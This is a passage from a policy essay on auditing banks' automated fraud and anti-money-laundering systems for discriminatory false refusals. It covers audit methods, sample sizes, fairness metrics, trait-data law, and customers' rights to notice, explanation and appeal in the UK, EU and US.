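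Using a separate threshold for each group would be open disparate treatment in US credit. It could also help fraudsters. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* warns that they can fake traits, for example by using software that makes them appear to be in another country. They would soon learn which country had the lenient threshold and could pretend to be there.

### Refused payments have no outcome

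All these calculations assume that the auditor knows which refused payments were fraudulent. Cardholders usually complain within weeks if a bank approves a fraudulent payment, but nobody learns what would have happened if a refused payment had gone through. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the same problem in account opening, and simulates a bank that treats every refused application as fraudulent when it trains the next model. Honest applicants then enter the records as fraudsters, so an auditor who relied on those records would find no false refusals. The paper recommends dealing with this problem before trying to guarantee fairness.

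The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the payments that the model would refuse. Michael Manapat of Stripe described this method in a conference talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his invented example, a model allows 900,000 payments, of which 890,000 are honest, and would refuse another 100,000. Stripe lets through a random 5% of those 100,000, or 5,000 payments, of which 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 honest. Each released payment represents 20, so the 100,000 would include about 80,000 fraudulent payments and 20,000 honest ones. Without the random approvals, the model would therefore refuse about 20,000 of the 910,000 honest payments, or 2.2%. An auditor can repeat this calculation for each group.

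Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. A payment released with a probability of 0.2 counts as five in the estimate, and one released with a probability of 0.01 counts as a hundred. Releasing payments this way loses less money to fraud, but a few heavily weighted payments can make the estimate unstable.

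The cost of releasing a random sample of refused payments can be modest. In the earlier example of a million payments, the bank refused 5,795, of which 800 were fraudulent. Releasing a random 5% of the refused payments would let through about 40 frauds and 250 honest payments. At $100 a payment, the bank would lose about $4,000 to fraud and earn about $500 in fees.

Random release is unsuitable for some refusals. A bank may not release a payment that it believes is going to a sanctioned person, and it should not let a customer send her savings to a suspected scammer just to collect data. Random release also reveals little about money laundering, because a suspicious transfer that goes through seldom produces a victim who complains, so the bank mostly learns about the customers it chooses to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers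 select claims for investigation at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to how suspicious it looks, instead of always taking the most suspicious. Banks could select some of the alerts they investigate in the same way.

After refusing a payment, a bank can text the cardholder to ask whether she made it. Many banks already do this, so the evidence is easy to collect. Following up also works for holds and closures, where the customer can send documents. But thieves sometimes control the victim's phone, and a scam victim will sincerely confirm the payment.

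Unequal response rates are a bigger problem for an audit. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 customers in each of two groups, and 60% of those in the first group reply but only 30% of those in the second. If the bank counted only confirmed cases, it would find 600 false refusals in the first group and 300 in the second, although it wrongly refused the same number in each. The auditor should telephone a random sample of the customers who did not reply, in their own language where necessary.

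**Matched test payments.** In the third method, an auditor sends pairs of payments that differ only in a name or note, much as Agan and Starr did with job applications. An auditor with access to the bank's system can score each of 10,000 past transfers twice, once with the reference "gift for Emma" and once with "gift for Fatima". Any change in the decision must be due to the name. The auditor doesn't need trait data or knowledge of which transfers were fraudulent.

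An outsider without access can send real transfers instead, which also tests the analysts who review holds. Opening accounts under invented names would be illegal in most countries, so the testers must be real customers. Their account histories will differ, so each tester should send every version of the transfer. The order should be random, because the first odd-looking transfer may affect how the bank treats the second.

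| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random release | Card payments | Costs money in fraud and yields few cases for small groups |
| Following up customers | Card payments, holds and closures | Groups may reply at different rates |
| Matched test payments | Transfers and sanctions screening | Misses proxies spread through an account's history |

### How large a sample the audit needs

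To tell two false refusal rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, an auditor needs roughly this many honest payments from each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real gap. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. For rates of 1.0% and 1.5%, the audit needs about 7,700 payments per group.

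That figure assumes that the auditor knows which refused payments were honest. If she learns this only for a random 5% of refusals, she needs about 20 times as many.

| False refusal rates | Honest payments per group, all outcomes known | Honest payments per group, 5% random release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1.0% | 4,700 | 94,000 |
| 1.0% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 157,000 |
| 1.0% and 1.1% | 163,000 | 3.3 million |

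A large card issuer handles enough payments for most of these comparisons, but a small bank may not. If a religious group makes one payment in a thousand, the bank needs about 7.7 million payments to get 7,700 from that group. The formula also applies only to independent payments. If each customer in the sample makes ten payments, and one refusal makes the next more likely, the auditor could easily need twice as many payments.

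Matched tests often need far fewer payments because the gaps they measure can be larger. If a bank holds 5% of transfers to recipients with English names and 20% of transfers to recipients with Arabic names, about 73 transfers to each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

### Judging the gap

US employment regulators have long used a four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* applied the same cut-off to mortgages. In the cluster described above, lenders accepted 55.2% of Black applicants and 79.7% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.69.

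This rule is almost useless for card payments because banks accept nearly all of them. A bank that refused 15% of one group's honest payments and 1% of another's would have acceptance rates of 85% and 99%. The ratio is 0.86, so the bank would pass. An auditor should instead compare refusal rates, which differ by a factor of 15.

The ratio and the difference can also move in opposite directions. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) simulated a screening system that flags people in census records when enough of their attributes match a target profile. With a threshold of three matches, it falsely flagged 69.6% of Asian and Pacific Islander men and 16.9% of Black women, a ratio of about 4. With a threshold of seven, the rates fell to 7.7% and 0.1%. The difference between the rates shrank from 53 percentage points to less than 8, but the ratio rose above 100. An auditor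 who published only the ratio would have reported that the system had become much less fair, even though it falsely flagged fewer people in both groups.

In a large sample, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. With five million honest payments per group, a bank could reliably detect a difference between refusal rates of 1.00% and 1.02%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. Its analysis of COMPAS used a tolerance of one percentage point and searched combinations of race, sex and age. It flagged Black men under 25, a group that separate checks of race and age might have missed.

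The law should also specify who bears the burden of proof. Suppose it tolerates a gap of 0.2 percentage points between two groups' false refusal rates, and an audit of 7,700 honest payments per group finds rates of 1.0% and 1.5%. The plausible range for the gap is about 0.15 to 0.85 points. An auditor who had to prove that the gap exceeds 0.2 points would narrowly fail, while a bank that had to prove it is below 0.2 would fail badly. Placing the burden on the bank gives it a reason to collect more data, whereas placing it on the auditor lets the bank benefit from a small sample.

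### Looking for a less harmful model

It is easier to show that a gap is unjustified if the bank could have used a fairer model that catches almost as many frauds. In the earlier example of two groups of 10,000, a rival model might catch 156 frauds in group A and 78 in group B, six fewer in total, while refusing 400 honest payments in group A instead of 640, and 280 in group B instead of 320. Group A's false refusal rate would fall from 6.5% to 4.1%, and group B's from 3.2% to 2.8%.

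The rival model lets through six more frauds, which cost $600 at $100 a payment. It also lets through 280 more honest payments, which earn $560 in fees if each is worth $2. The bank would keep the existing model to save $40. If the auditor also counts even a small loss to each honest customer refused, the rival model is clearly better. A British bank would then struggle to defend the existing model as proportionate under the Equality Act. Regulation B no longer requires US lenders to make this comparison.

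The comparison depends on random release because the rival model would approve some payments that the existing model refuses, and nobody knows how many of those are fraudulent unless some are released. Manapat used the same weighted sample to estimate what would happen at a different threshold.

A correction that improves fairness overall can also leave some groups relatively worse off. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* reports this result for a model of customer spending. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against fairness for many models and discarding any model that another beats on both. Managers then have to choose among the rest, and an auditor can ask them to explain the choice.

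### What public audits have found

No public audit appears to report false refusal rates by religion or ethnicity for a named bank, card network or payment processor. The closest evidence is from the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026), which examined a sample of the unusual transaction reports that banks had sent to the national financial intelligence unit. The person concerned had a foreign-sounding surname in 61.8% of the sampled reports, well above the share of the population with a migration background. If a quarter of bank customers had such names, banks would be reporting those customers nearly five times as often as others.

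The court called this a possible sign of discrimination but could not explain it. Its full report in Dutch, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, notes that many of the names came from the Middle East and Eastern Europe. Sanctions and official lists of high-risk countries would account for some of the banks' reports, and migrant workers may more often be victims of labour exploitation, which banks also report. The auditors did not know how many of the reported customers had laundered money, so they could not calculate the rate of false reports. A report is also different from a refusal, though some reports recorded that the bank had closed the account.

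Interviews by the Netherlands Court of Audit also suggest that banks treat religious groups differently. Mosques said that banks asked about the purpose and source of their transactions, even when these involved neither cash nor foreign transfers. The Catholic and Protestant churches that the auditors interviewed did not have this experience. The court accepts that treating groups differently could be justified if the checks worked and reflected real risk. But neither the ministers nor the central bank had evaluated the results, so this justification was missing.

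For *Countering discrimination*, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, asked 25 banks what they do to prevent discrimination. Together, these banks serve 98% of Dutch retail and small-business customers. A follow-up by DNB (2025) added payment companies and sanctions checks, and found that banks had made progress. But a survey of policies does not show whom the banks refuse. The court's report also mentions that DNB found banks' anti-discrimination policies mostly concerned their own staff and said little about how to treat customers.

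According to privacy-web.nl, the Dutch human rights institute found that ING had discriminated against two customers by blocking and checking their payments. ING's software compared names with a sanctions list, which made it more likely to flag people with non-Dutch names. The institute accepted that the aim was legitimate but still ruled against the bank. The case shows that a neutral name check can break equality law, but it involved only two customers, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

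The Dutch student finance agency Duo has had a much fuller audit. Between 2012 and 2023, it used an algorithm to score students' risk of misusing grants. The consultancy PwC found that the agency's fraud checks had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities, according to DutchNews.nl's *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024). Snoek and colleagues (2025) then studied more than 250,000 students with a method that needs no trait data. It sorts people into clusters that the algorithm treats differently, and investigators look at what the people in each cluster have in common. The method detected the known disparity between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background. A bank could use it to decide where to look, but would still need trait data to measure any disparity.

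US cases show how many people false refusals can affect. *Comments of National Consumer Law Center on behalf of its low-income clients* (Williamson, 2024) describes a federal order that Wells Fargo pay $160 million to more than a million people. The bank had wrongly frozen or closed accounts between 2011 and 2016, relying largely on an automated fraud detector. Bank of America froze 350,000 unemployment benefit cards in California, many of which belonged to people entitled to the money. Neither case produced public rates of false refusal by race or religion, so the cases don't show who suffers most. Williamson wants bank examiners to test account-monitoring models for discriminatory effects, which would produce those rates.

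*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports a test on public card data that estimated cardholders' race from their postcodes. It found no significant differences between groups in how much the model's ten main inputs contributed to scores. However, the test did not compare refusals of honest customers between groups. Small differences in contributions can add up across inputs and push more of one group's payments over the threshold.

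### What the auditor must be given

An auditor of refusals needs both the banks' criteria and counts of the cases they considered. The Netherlands Court of Audit could not explain its 61.8% figure partly because it did not investigate the banks themselves and never learned what criteria they used. It also could not see transactions that a bank had looked into and cleared. The Comptroller's review of US banks had plenty of internal papers but no count of how many customers of each kind had applied.

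| Evidence | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| A log of every attempted payment, including approved ones | To calculate rates and not just count complaints |
| The score, threshold and any rule that applied | To tell the model's refusals from those caused by a hand-written rule |
| Every model version, with dates of use | To rerun past payments and send matched tests |
| Staff overrides, with times and reasons | To check whether analysts release some groups' payments more readily |
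| Refused cases and anything learned later | To identify false refusals |
| The probability of random release | To weight the released payments correctly |

The log should include hand-written rules, because fraud investigators add them at short notice when a new attack appears and may delete them days later. Without them, an auditor would blame the model for refusals that a rule caused. The bank should also hand over the complete log, or let the auditor draw the sample, so that it cannot choose which refusals she sees.

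Bank contracts with outside suppliers need to provide for this access, especially if the supplier calculates the score and the bank sees only the result. US secrecy rules generally keep suspicious activity reports from outside auditors, so an auditor would have to work from the alerts, transactions and closures, or leave that part of the audit to a government supervisor.

### Who may hold the trait data

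Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets companies process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, religion and political opinions, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original AI Act excluded fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so most fraud models will probably fall under the clause for "other AI systems". That clause permits bias testing but explicitly does not require it.

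To use specially protected data, the bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also keep the data from being "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". On a literal reading, an independent auditor could not see them, though a contractor working under the bank's instructions might not count as another party. It is safer for the auditor to write the test, the bank to run it under observation, and the auditor to receive only totals. Sex, age and nationality are not specially protected, so an audit of those needs only an ordinary legal basis.

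British law has a separate exception for monitoring equality of treatment. It covers data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which the bank may not use to make decisions about the individuals concerned. It does not cover political opinions, so a British bank that wanted to audit refusals by political opinion would probably have to ask for explicit consent.

Mortgages are the main exception to the US ban on asking credit applicants about protected traits. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex, which is why so many published audits concern mortgages. Regulation B also lets lenders ask about protected traits for a self-test, and protects the results from disclosure if the lender corrects any likely violation. This protection covers only tests that create new information, such as matched applications from mystery shoppers, and not analysis of existing loan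 files. As Williamson notes, an ordinary current account is not credit under that law, so the ban does not apply to customers who have only a debit card.

A bank can also measure gaps without creating a file that lists customers' traits. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that LinkedIn uses to check its ranking models for racial gaps. One team holds each member's estimated probability of belonging to each racial group, and another holds the models' results. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers so that they can match records without revealing the identifiers. The first team multiplies the encrypted results by the probabilities and adds up the products, without being able to read the results. The second team decrypts only the totals. The system then deletes the individual data and the keys.

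For payments, the same arithmetic would give a group's false refusal rate as

Σ *q*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *q*ᵢ,

where the sums run over honest payments, *q*ᵢ is the estimated chance that the customer belongs to the group, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the bank refused the payment and 0 if it did not. Uncertain estimates shrink the gap. Suppose members make up 10% of customers and have a false refusal rate of 1.5%, compared with 1.0% for others. If the estimates average 0.7 for members and 0.033 for everyone else, the measured rates will be about 1.35% and 1.02%, and a third of the gap will disappear.

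Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had stated their race. Osoba and colleagues rejected a method that relied on correcting this self-selected sample because it identified the direction of bias correctly but did not reliably estimate its size. A bank auditing refusals by religion could probably distinguish a refusal rate of 1.0% from one of 1.5% if it recruited 3,000 Muslim volunteers and a similar number of others, with ten payments each. It would still have to find out which refused payments were honest.

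## Giving reasons and hearing appeals

An audit of refusals takes months and needs thousands of payments, so it does little to help a customer whose rent is due on Tuesday. She needs to know that the bank has stopped her payment, why, and what evidence would persuade it to release the payment. Someone with the authority to release it then has to read her answer, and she needs an outside body to appeal to if that person refuses.

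Press reports from the autumn of 2026 show how long this can take. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) reports that Revolut suspended an Oxfordshire woman's account, which held a £37,000 house deposit, for nearly three weeks during a "routine security review". *Revolut leaves customers cut off from salary and start-up business account* (Irish Times, 2026) describes two more customers who struggled to get answers. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, had waited 18 months for about $50,000 that was in his account when Bank of America closed it. He is suing for the money and for protections for other customers. Newspapers choose the worst cases, and a bank may have had good grounds for suspicion in any of these.

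### Notice

A bank's duty to notify a customer depends on whether it is refusing a payment or closing an account. EU law requires the bank to notify the customer promptly of a refused payment, under an article reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 79 Refusal of payment orders* (2016), and the UK kept the same rule after Brexit. EU banks must normally give two months' notice before closing an account. US federal law sets no general notice period for closing a current account, so the notice required depends on the contract.

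The UK now has the longest notice period. Since 28 April 2026, banks and other payment firms have had to give at least 90 days' notice before they end an open-ended contract. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination)* (2025) explains that two months was too short for people and businesses to find another provider. But the rule covers only contracts made on or after that date, so customers with older contracts still get two months. Firms can also agree with larger businesses not to apply the rule, though not with consumers, charities or the smallest businesses. The law firm DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) recommends this opt-out to payment companies as the most obvious way to reduce the rule's impact.

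The 90-day rule applies to terminations, so it would not have helped the Oxfordshire couple, whose account was frozen. Advance warning of a freeze would defeat its purpose, because a thief would empty the account. The bank can still tell the customer as soon as the freeze begins. It should send a text message or letter as well as an app notification, because the freeze may have locked the app. The notice should make clear whether the bank has declined one payment, held some money or closed the account. If a card payment was refused, the notice should name the company that refused it, so that the customer doesn't call her bank about a refusal by the processor.

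Sometimes the notice goes to the sender of a payment when it should go to the recipient. Under a new EU Payment Services Regulation, a bank that receives a payment and has objective reasons to suspect fraud may send the money back. In the April 2026 text from the Council of the EU (2026), the receiving bank gives its reasons to the sender's bank, within ten seconds for an instant payment, and the sender's bank informs the sender. The paragraphs on these returns do not require anyone to tell the recipient. If a bank returned a worker's wages, she would probably first hear about it from her employer.

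### What a bank may reveal

American banks often explain their silence by citing the secrecy of suspicious activity reports, which they file about possible crimes. Revealing a report can be a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Secrecy protects investigations, because a suspect who learns of a report may destroy evidence or move the money. It also protects the bank employees who file the reports and encourages them to keep filing. Silence is the safe choice for a nervous employee, who risks prosecution if she reveals too much and usually nothing if she refuses to explain.

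FinCEN tried to correct this on 2 September 2026 with its *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the Comptroller and the credit-union regulator. Under the statement, a bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists, but it may discuss the underlying facts with the customer. It may give the dates, amounts and parties of the suspicious transactions, ask where the money came from, and say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. This is lawful even if a knowledgeable customer could deduce from the facts that the bank had filed a report.

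Suppose a bank is closing a café owner's account after £9,000 of unexplained cash deposits. Under the agencies' interpretation, an American bank in that position could ask for her till records and tell her which deposits it was unable to explain. It could not tell her that it had reported the deposits, and its staff should not answer if she asks whether it did.

The statement does not require banks to explain anything, and it leaves the law and the agencies' supervisory expectations unchanged. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026), a law firm's advice to banks, recommends rewriting customer letters so that they don't withhold explanations by default, but warns that the statement is not a safe harbour. A bank is therefore still responsible if it misjudges what a letter reveals.

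### Should banks have to explain?

Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that US regulators should turn this permission into an obligation. The best reason is that customers can correct mistakes only if they know about them. A bank's file may contain another person's conviction or the wrong type of business, and usually only the customer can spot the error. A duty to explain would also give inspectors a written reason for every closure.

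The argument against giving reasons is that they help criminals avoid detection. A launderer who runs twenty accounts and learns that one bank noticed his March cash deposits can change how he uses the other nineteen. This objection is stronger for money laundering, where a suspect may not know for months that anyone is watching, than for stolen cards. A card thief already knows within seconds whether each attempt has worked, and he learns very little more from being told "we suspected that someone else was using your card".

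A bank can reduce the danger by disclosing facts and withholding its methods. The café owner needs to know which deposits to explain, but not that the alert goes off at £8,000 or gives extra weight to deposits made at several branches. A launderer would still learn that the bank had noticed those deposits, so some exception for active investigations is necessary, though it is hard to keep that exception from covering most cases.

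The UK's 2026 rules require a bank closing an account to give a reason "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure, and to tell the customer how to complain. "Risk appetite" would not meet that standard. The exceptions cover money laundering, terrorist finance, immigration law, customers who gave false information when they applied, and threats to staff. DLA Piper notes that none covers reputation risk, so a bank that dropped a new customer today for the reasons in Coutts' minutes would have to disclose those reasons to the customer.

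The crime exception is much broader. A firm can depart from the notice requirements if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone is using the account for serious crime. HM Treasury first proposed requiring reasonable belief, but lowered the threshold after banks objected that belief was too hard to establish. Suspected financial crime was one of the two most common reasons that firms gave the Financial Conduct Authority for closing accounts in 2022–23. An alert can provide reasonable grounds for suspicion even if most alerts of its kind are false. Many of the customers who most need to answer a suspicion may therefore not be told why their accounts were closed.

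Once ordinary closures come with 90 days' notice and a reason, a customer who gets neither can guess that the bank suspects a crime. Silence therefore still warns criminals, and it leaves honest customers knowing that they are under suspicion but not what they need to answer. The American approach handles this better, because the bank can put the same kind of facts in every letter whether or not it has filed a report. A drafter could combine that approach with the British duty to explain, and require the bank to log each use of the crime exception so that a supervisor can check a sample.

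Cost is a weak objection. HM Treasury expects the British rules to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years, mostly for updating their systems and policies. If banks keep closing 343,000 accounts a year, as they did in 2021–22, that is about £22 per closure.

| Rule | Refusals it covers | What the bank must tell the customer | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Payment Services Directive | Refused payments | The refusal and, "if possible", the reasons and how to correct factual mistakes | In force; the UK has an equivalent |
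| New EU Payment Services Regulation | Refused and returned payments | Much the same, with notice to the sender when money goes back | Not yet law |
| UK termination rules | Closures | Specific reasons, 90 days ahead, with crime and other exceptions | In force for contracts made since 28 April 2026 |
| EU data protection law | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | How the decision used the customer's data | In force |
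| US Regulation B | Refused credit, but not declined card purchases | The specific main reasons, at once or on request | In force |
| US joint statement | Any suspicious activity, including freezes and closures | Nothing | Guidance since 2 September 2026 |

*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on the new EU Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. The chair of the Parliament's economic committee has said she would recommend accepting the text unamended, but Parliament had not voted by early November. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the Regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, so customers are unlikely to benefit before the middle of 2028. An earlier version of its article on refusals, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 65 Refusal of payment orders* (2024), kept the words "if possible".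 The April 2026 text does add that an unusual payment is not in itself grounds to suspect fraud, which would help someone who buys a car or a house once in a decade.

Credit applicants in the United States have had a firmer right for decades. A lender that rejects an applicant must notify her within 30 days and either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B expressly rules out "you did not meet our internal standards" and "your score was too low" as reasons. The July 2026 changes to the regulation kept the duty to explain. The duty does not normally apply when an issuer declines a purchase at the till, and it does not cover current accounts because they are not credit. If a US bank refuses to open an account because of a report from a specialist agency, such as ChexSystems, a different law requires the bank to name the agency so that the customer can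 get the report and dispute any errors.

### Rights over automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a right for customers when a bank decides by computer alone. A company may make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects this way only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the customer has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

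Banks can try to avoid this rule by having someone approve the computer's recommendations. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks, if a high score nearly always leads to a refusal.

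A second ruling, in February 2025, covered what the company must explain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the assessment had used her data. Sending her the formula would not be enough, since few people could understand it, but the company might comply by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

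For a refused transfer, such an explanation might be, "We would have allowed this payment if you had paid this person before." The customer can understand this without technical knowledge and can act on it. A frozen salary or a closed account is probably serious enough to trigger the right, but one declined £80 purchase probably isn't. Member states can also restrict these rights to protect criminal investigations.

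Since February 2026, UK law has let companies make most serious decisions by computer alone, provided that customers can learn about the decision, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply if the decision relies on specially protected data, such as a customer's religion. EU rules for money-laundering checks, by contrast, will become more demanding in July 2027. They will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses an automated process to refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

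### Evidence and review

Knowing the reason is of little use to a customer who can't reply to the bank. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, based on an investigation with the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), describes two people's cases. Atilio Andrade, who is from Ecuador, ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia. His Spanish bank blocked the accounts he used for it and never told him why. He moved to a second bank, which almost immediately froze his accounts too. After months of inquiries, he learned that the second bank had wrongly recorded his transfers as currency exchange, which banks treat as high-risk. The dispute lasted two years.

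Koffi Agodjro, a French imam, was a chaplain to athletes at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he discovered that the bank had closed his mosque's account. The bank gave no explanation, and the interior ministry told him that his was not an isolated case. Other Muslim groups had to keep opening accounts at new banks.

AlgorithmWatch could not establish whether software caused either closure. Andrade's first bank denied using AI to enforce account closures. The reporters then obtained compliance documents showing that the bank used automated systems to detect suspicious activity. The bank replied that algorithms did play a part but that a person always had the final say. This matters legally because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover decisions that a person really makes. AlgorithmWatch describes errors like these as very common, but two cases cannot show how common they are.

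Andrade's case shows what a good request for evidence would contain. If the second bank had written, "Our records list your business as a currency exchange. Please send your licence or registration", he could have answered the same day. A notice of a "routine security review" gives the customer nothing to answer. A bank should name the fact in doubt and the documents that would settle it, accept alternatives from people who are paid in cash or have recently moved, and offer a telephone line for customers who cannot use the app.

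A British or EU customer who gets no reason can ask the bank for her personal data, as Nigel Farage did at Coutts. Gherson, a law firm that sells help with such requests, reports in *AI and de-banking* (2026) that some people learn of the allegations against them only this way. But the bank normally has a month to reply and can withhold material that would harm a criminal investigation.

The person who reads the evidence must be able to reverse the decision. If she can only forward it to the team that froze the account, she isn't reviewing the appeal. More staff alone would not solve the problem. Jacques Sudre, chief compliance officer at La Banque Postale, told the reporters that banks in Paris alone had between 17,000 and 20,000 people assessing alerts. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, said that investigators err on the safe side because they don't want to be held responsible if a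 customer later proves to be a launderer. A bank could counter this by also recording wrongful freezes as errors, so that refusing everyone would no longer leave a reviewer with a clean record.

A 2025 note from the Council of the EU suggested a useful division of work between software and people. Its draft would have let a bank suspend a payment based on automated monitoring, but the bank would have had to assess the payment further before making a final decision. Each freeze would then start with a deadline for the bank to finish that assessment, and the customer would not have to complain to start the process.

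### Restoring the service

Reopening the account does not undo all the harm. A bank that suspects fraud may have placed a marker against the customer on a shared database, such as the one run by Cifas in the UK, where it can stay for six years. Other banks will see the marker and may turn her away. The bank that made the mistake should withdraw the marker, tell anyone who received it, and pay for the bounced direct debits.

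The bank should also correct whatever caused the refusal. If the problem was a shared name, the bank should record in its sanctions software that an analyst has cleared this customer, or the software will stop next month's transfer too. If her payment is labelled as fraud in the model's training data, the bank should correct the label. Andrade's bank would have had to change his business category and check whether other money-transfer shops had the same error.

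Sometimes the bank won't take a customer back. French law extends the EU right to a basic account to associations, so the central bank can make a bank accept a mosque as a customer. AlgorithmWatch describes these accounts as lacking debit cards and transfers, though EU law requires basic accounts for consumers to include both. The accounts have no overdraft, and opening one does not recover money that the old bank is still holding.

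### Going to the ombudsman

In the UK, consumers and small businesses can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a bank to pay compensation or put matters right. The ombudsman can accept evidence from the bank in confidence and give the customer only a summary, so a bank with real grounds for suspicion can show them to someone independent without disclosing them in full to the customer.

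The Financial Ombudsman Service's published figures show little about refusals. Its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* gives an uphold rate of 30% in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before. The ombudsman upholds a complaint when it changes the outcome in the customer's favour. But these rates cover everything from car insurance to credit cards. Current accounts were the most complained-about product, with 8,900 cases between April and June 2026, and International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* attributes those cases mainly to fraud and scams. Many of those customers probably complained that their bank had let a payment through, rather than that it had wrongly refused one.

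The fall from 34% to 30% is not good evidence that banks have improved either, because the mix of complaints has changed. Representatives, including relatives and claims companies, brought 45% of cases in April to June 2025 and only 10% a year later, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Professional representatives now pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* reports that banks pay £650 a case after their first three, which gives a bank some reason to settle a small dispute early. Customers withdrew or abandoned nearly a third of complaints in the previous financial year, but 19% between April and December. A separate count of freezes and closures, with an uphold rate for each, would be far more useful than any of these totals.

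Americans have no equivalent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks and publishes data about them, but it does not decide who is right. A customer can sue, as Horn did, unless her account agreement requires private arbitration.

### Seventy-two hours or eight weeks

Suppose a hospital porter in Leeds earns £1,900 a month after tax and spends £1,800 of it, including £850 in rent. Her wages arrive on a Friday, a monitoring system flags them because her employer has changed its payroll company, and her bank freezes the account. The table compares a review that must finish within 72 hours with the ordinary complaint process. UK rules give a bank up to eight weeks to answer most complaints, but 15 business days for most complaints about payment services, or 35 in exceptional cases.

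| Day | With a 72-hour review | With a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Friday | The bank asks for a payslip and she sends it | She complains through the app |
| 3, Monday | A reviewer releases the wages | She has no answer |
| 4, Tuesday | She pays her rent | She misses her rent |
| 21 | | The 15-business-day limit expires, unless the bank extends it |
| 31 | | Her next wages reach a new account, if she has managed to open one |
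| 56 | | The eight-week limit expires and she can go to the ombudsman |
| About 147 | | The ombudsman decides, if it takes three months |

The last line is optimistic, since the ombudsman resolves slightly less than half of its cases within three months. Even if the porter opens a basic account before the next payday, she will have borrowed £1,800 to get through the first month. She can spare £100 a month, so without the frozen wages she would need a year and a half to repay it. Compensation may eventually cover the interest, but it will come too late to stop her landlord from writing to her in the second week.

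Since October 2024, British law has allowed a bank to delay a customer's outgoing payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual next-day deadline if it suspects a scammer is behind the payment. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless that would be unlawful, and cover any resulting interest or charges. A similar limit for frozen wages would require staff to work at weekends, because many people are paid on a Friday.

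Some cases cannot be resolved within three days. If a UK bank suspects that the money itself is criminal, it may ask the National Crime Agency for consent before releasing it, and the agency has seven working days to reply. If the agency refuses, the freeze can last another month, or longer with a court's permission. The law still lets a bank process payments below £3,000 on a suspicious account without asking for consent each time, and the porter's £850 rent is well under that limit. A sound procedure would therefore set one deadline for deciding about the account and a much shorter one for deciding whether to allow payments for rent, food and medicine in the meantime.

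### What an appeal cannot find

The porter can prove that the frozen money is her wages. But she knows only her own case, and neither she nor her reviewer can tell from it whether the bank freezes Muslim porters' money more often than others'. If the reviewer releases her money within a day, he corrects one mistake but may leave in place a model that will repeat it with her colleagues.

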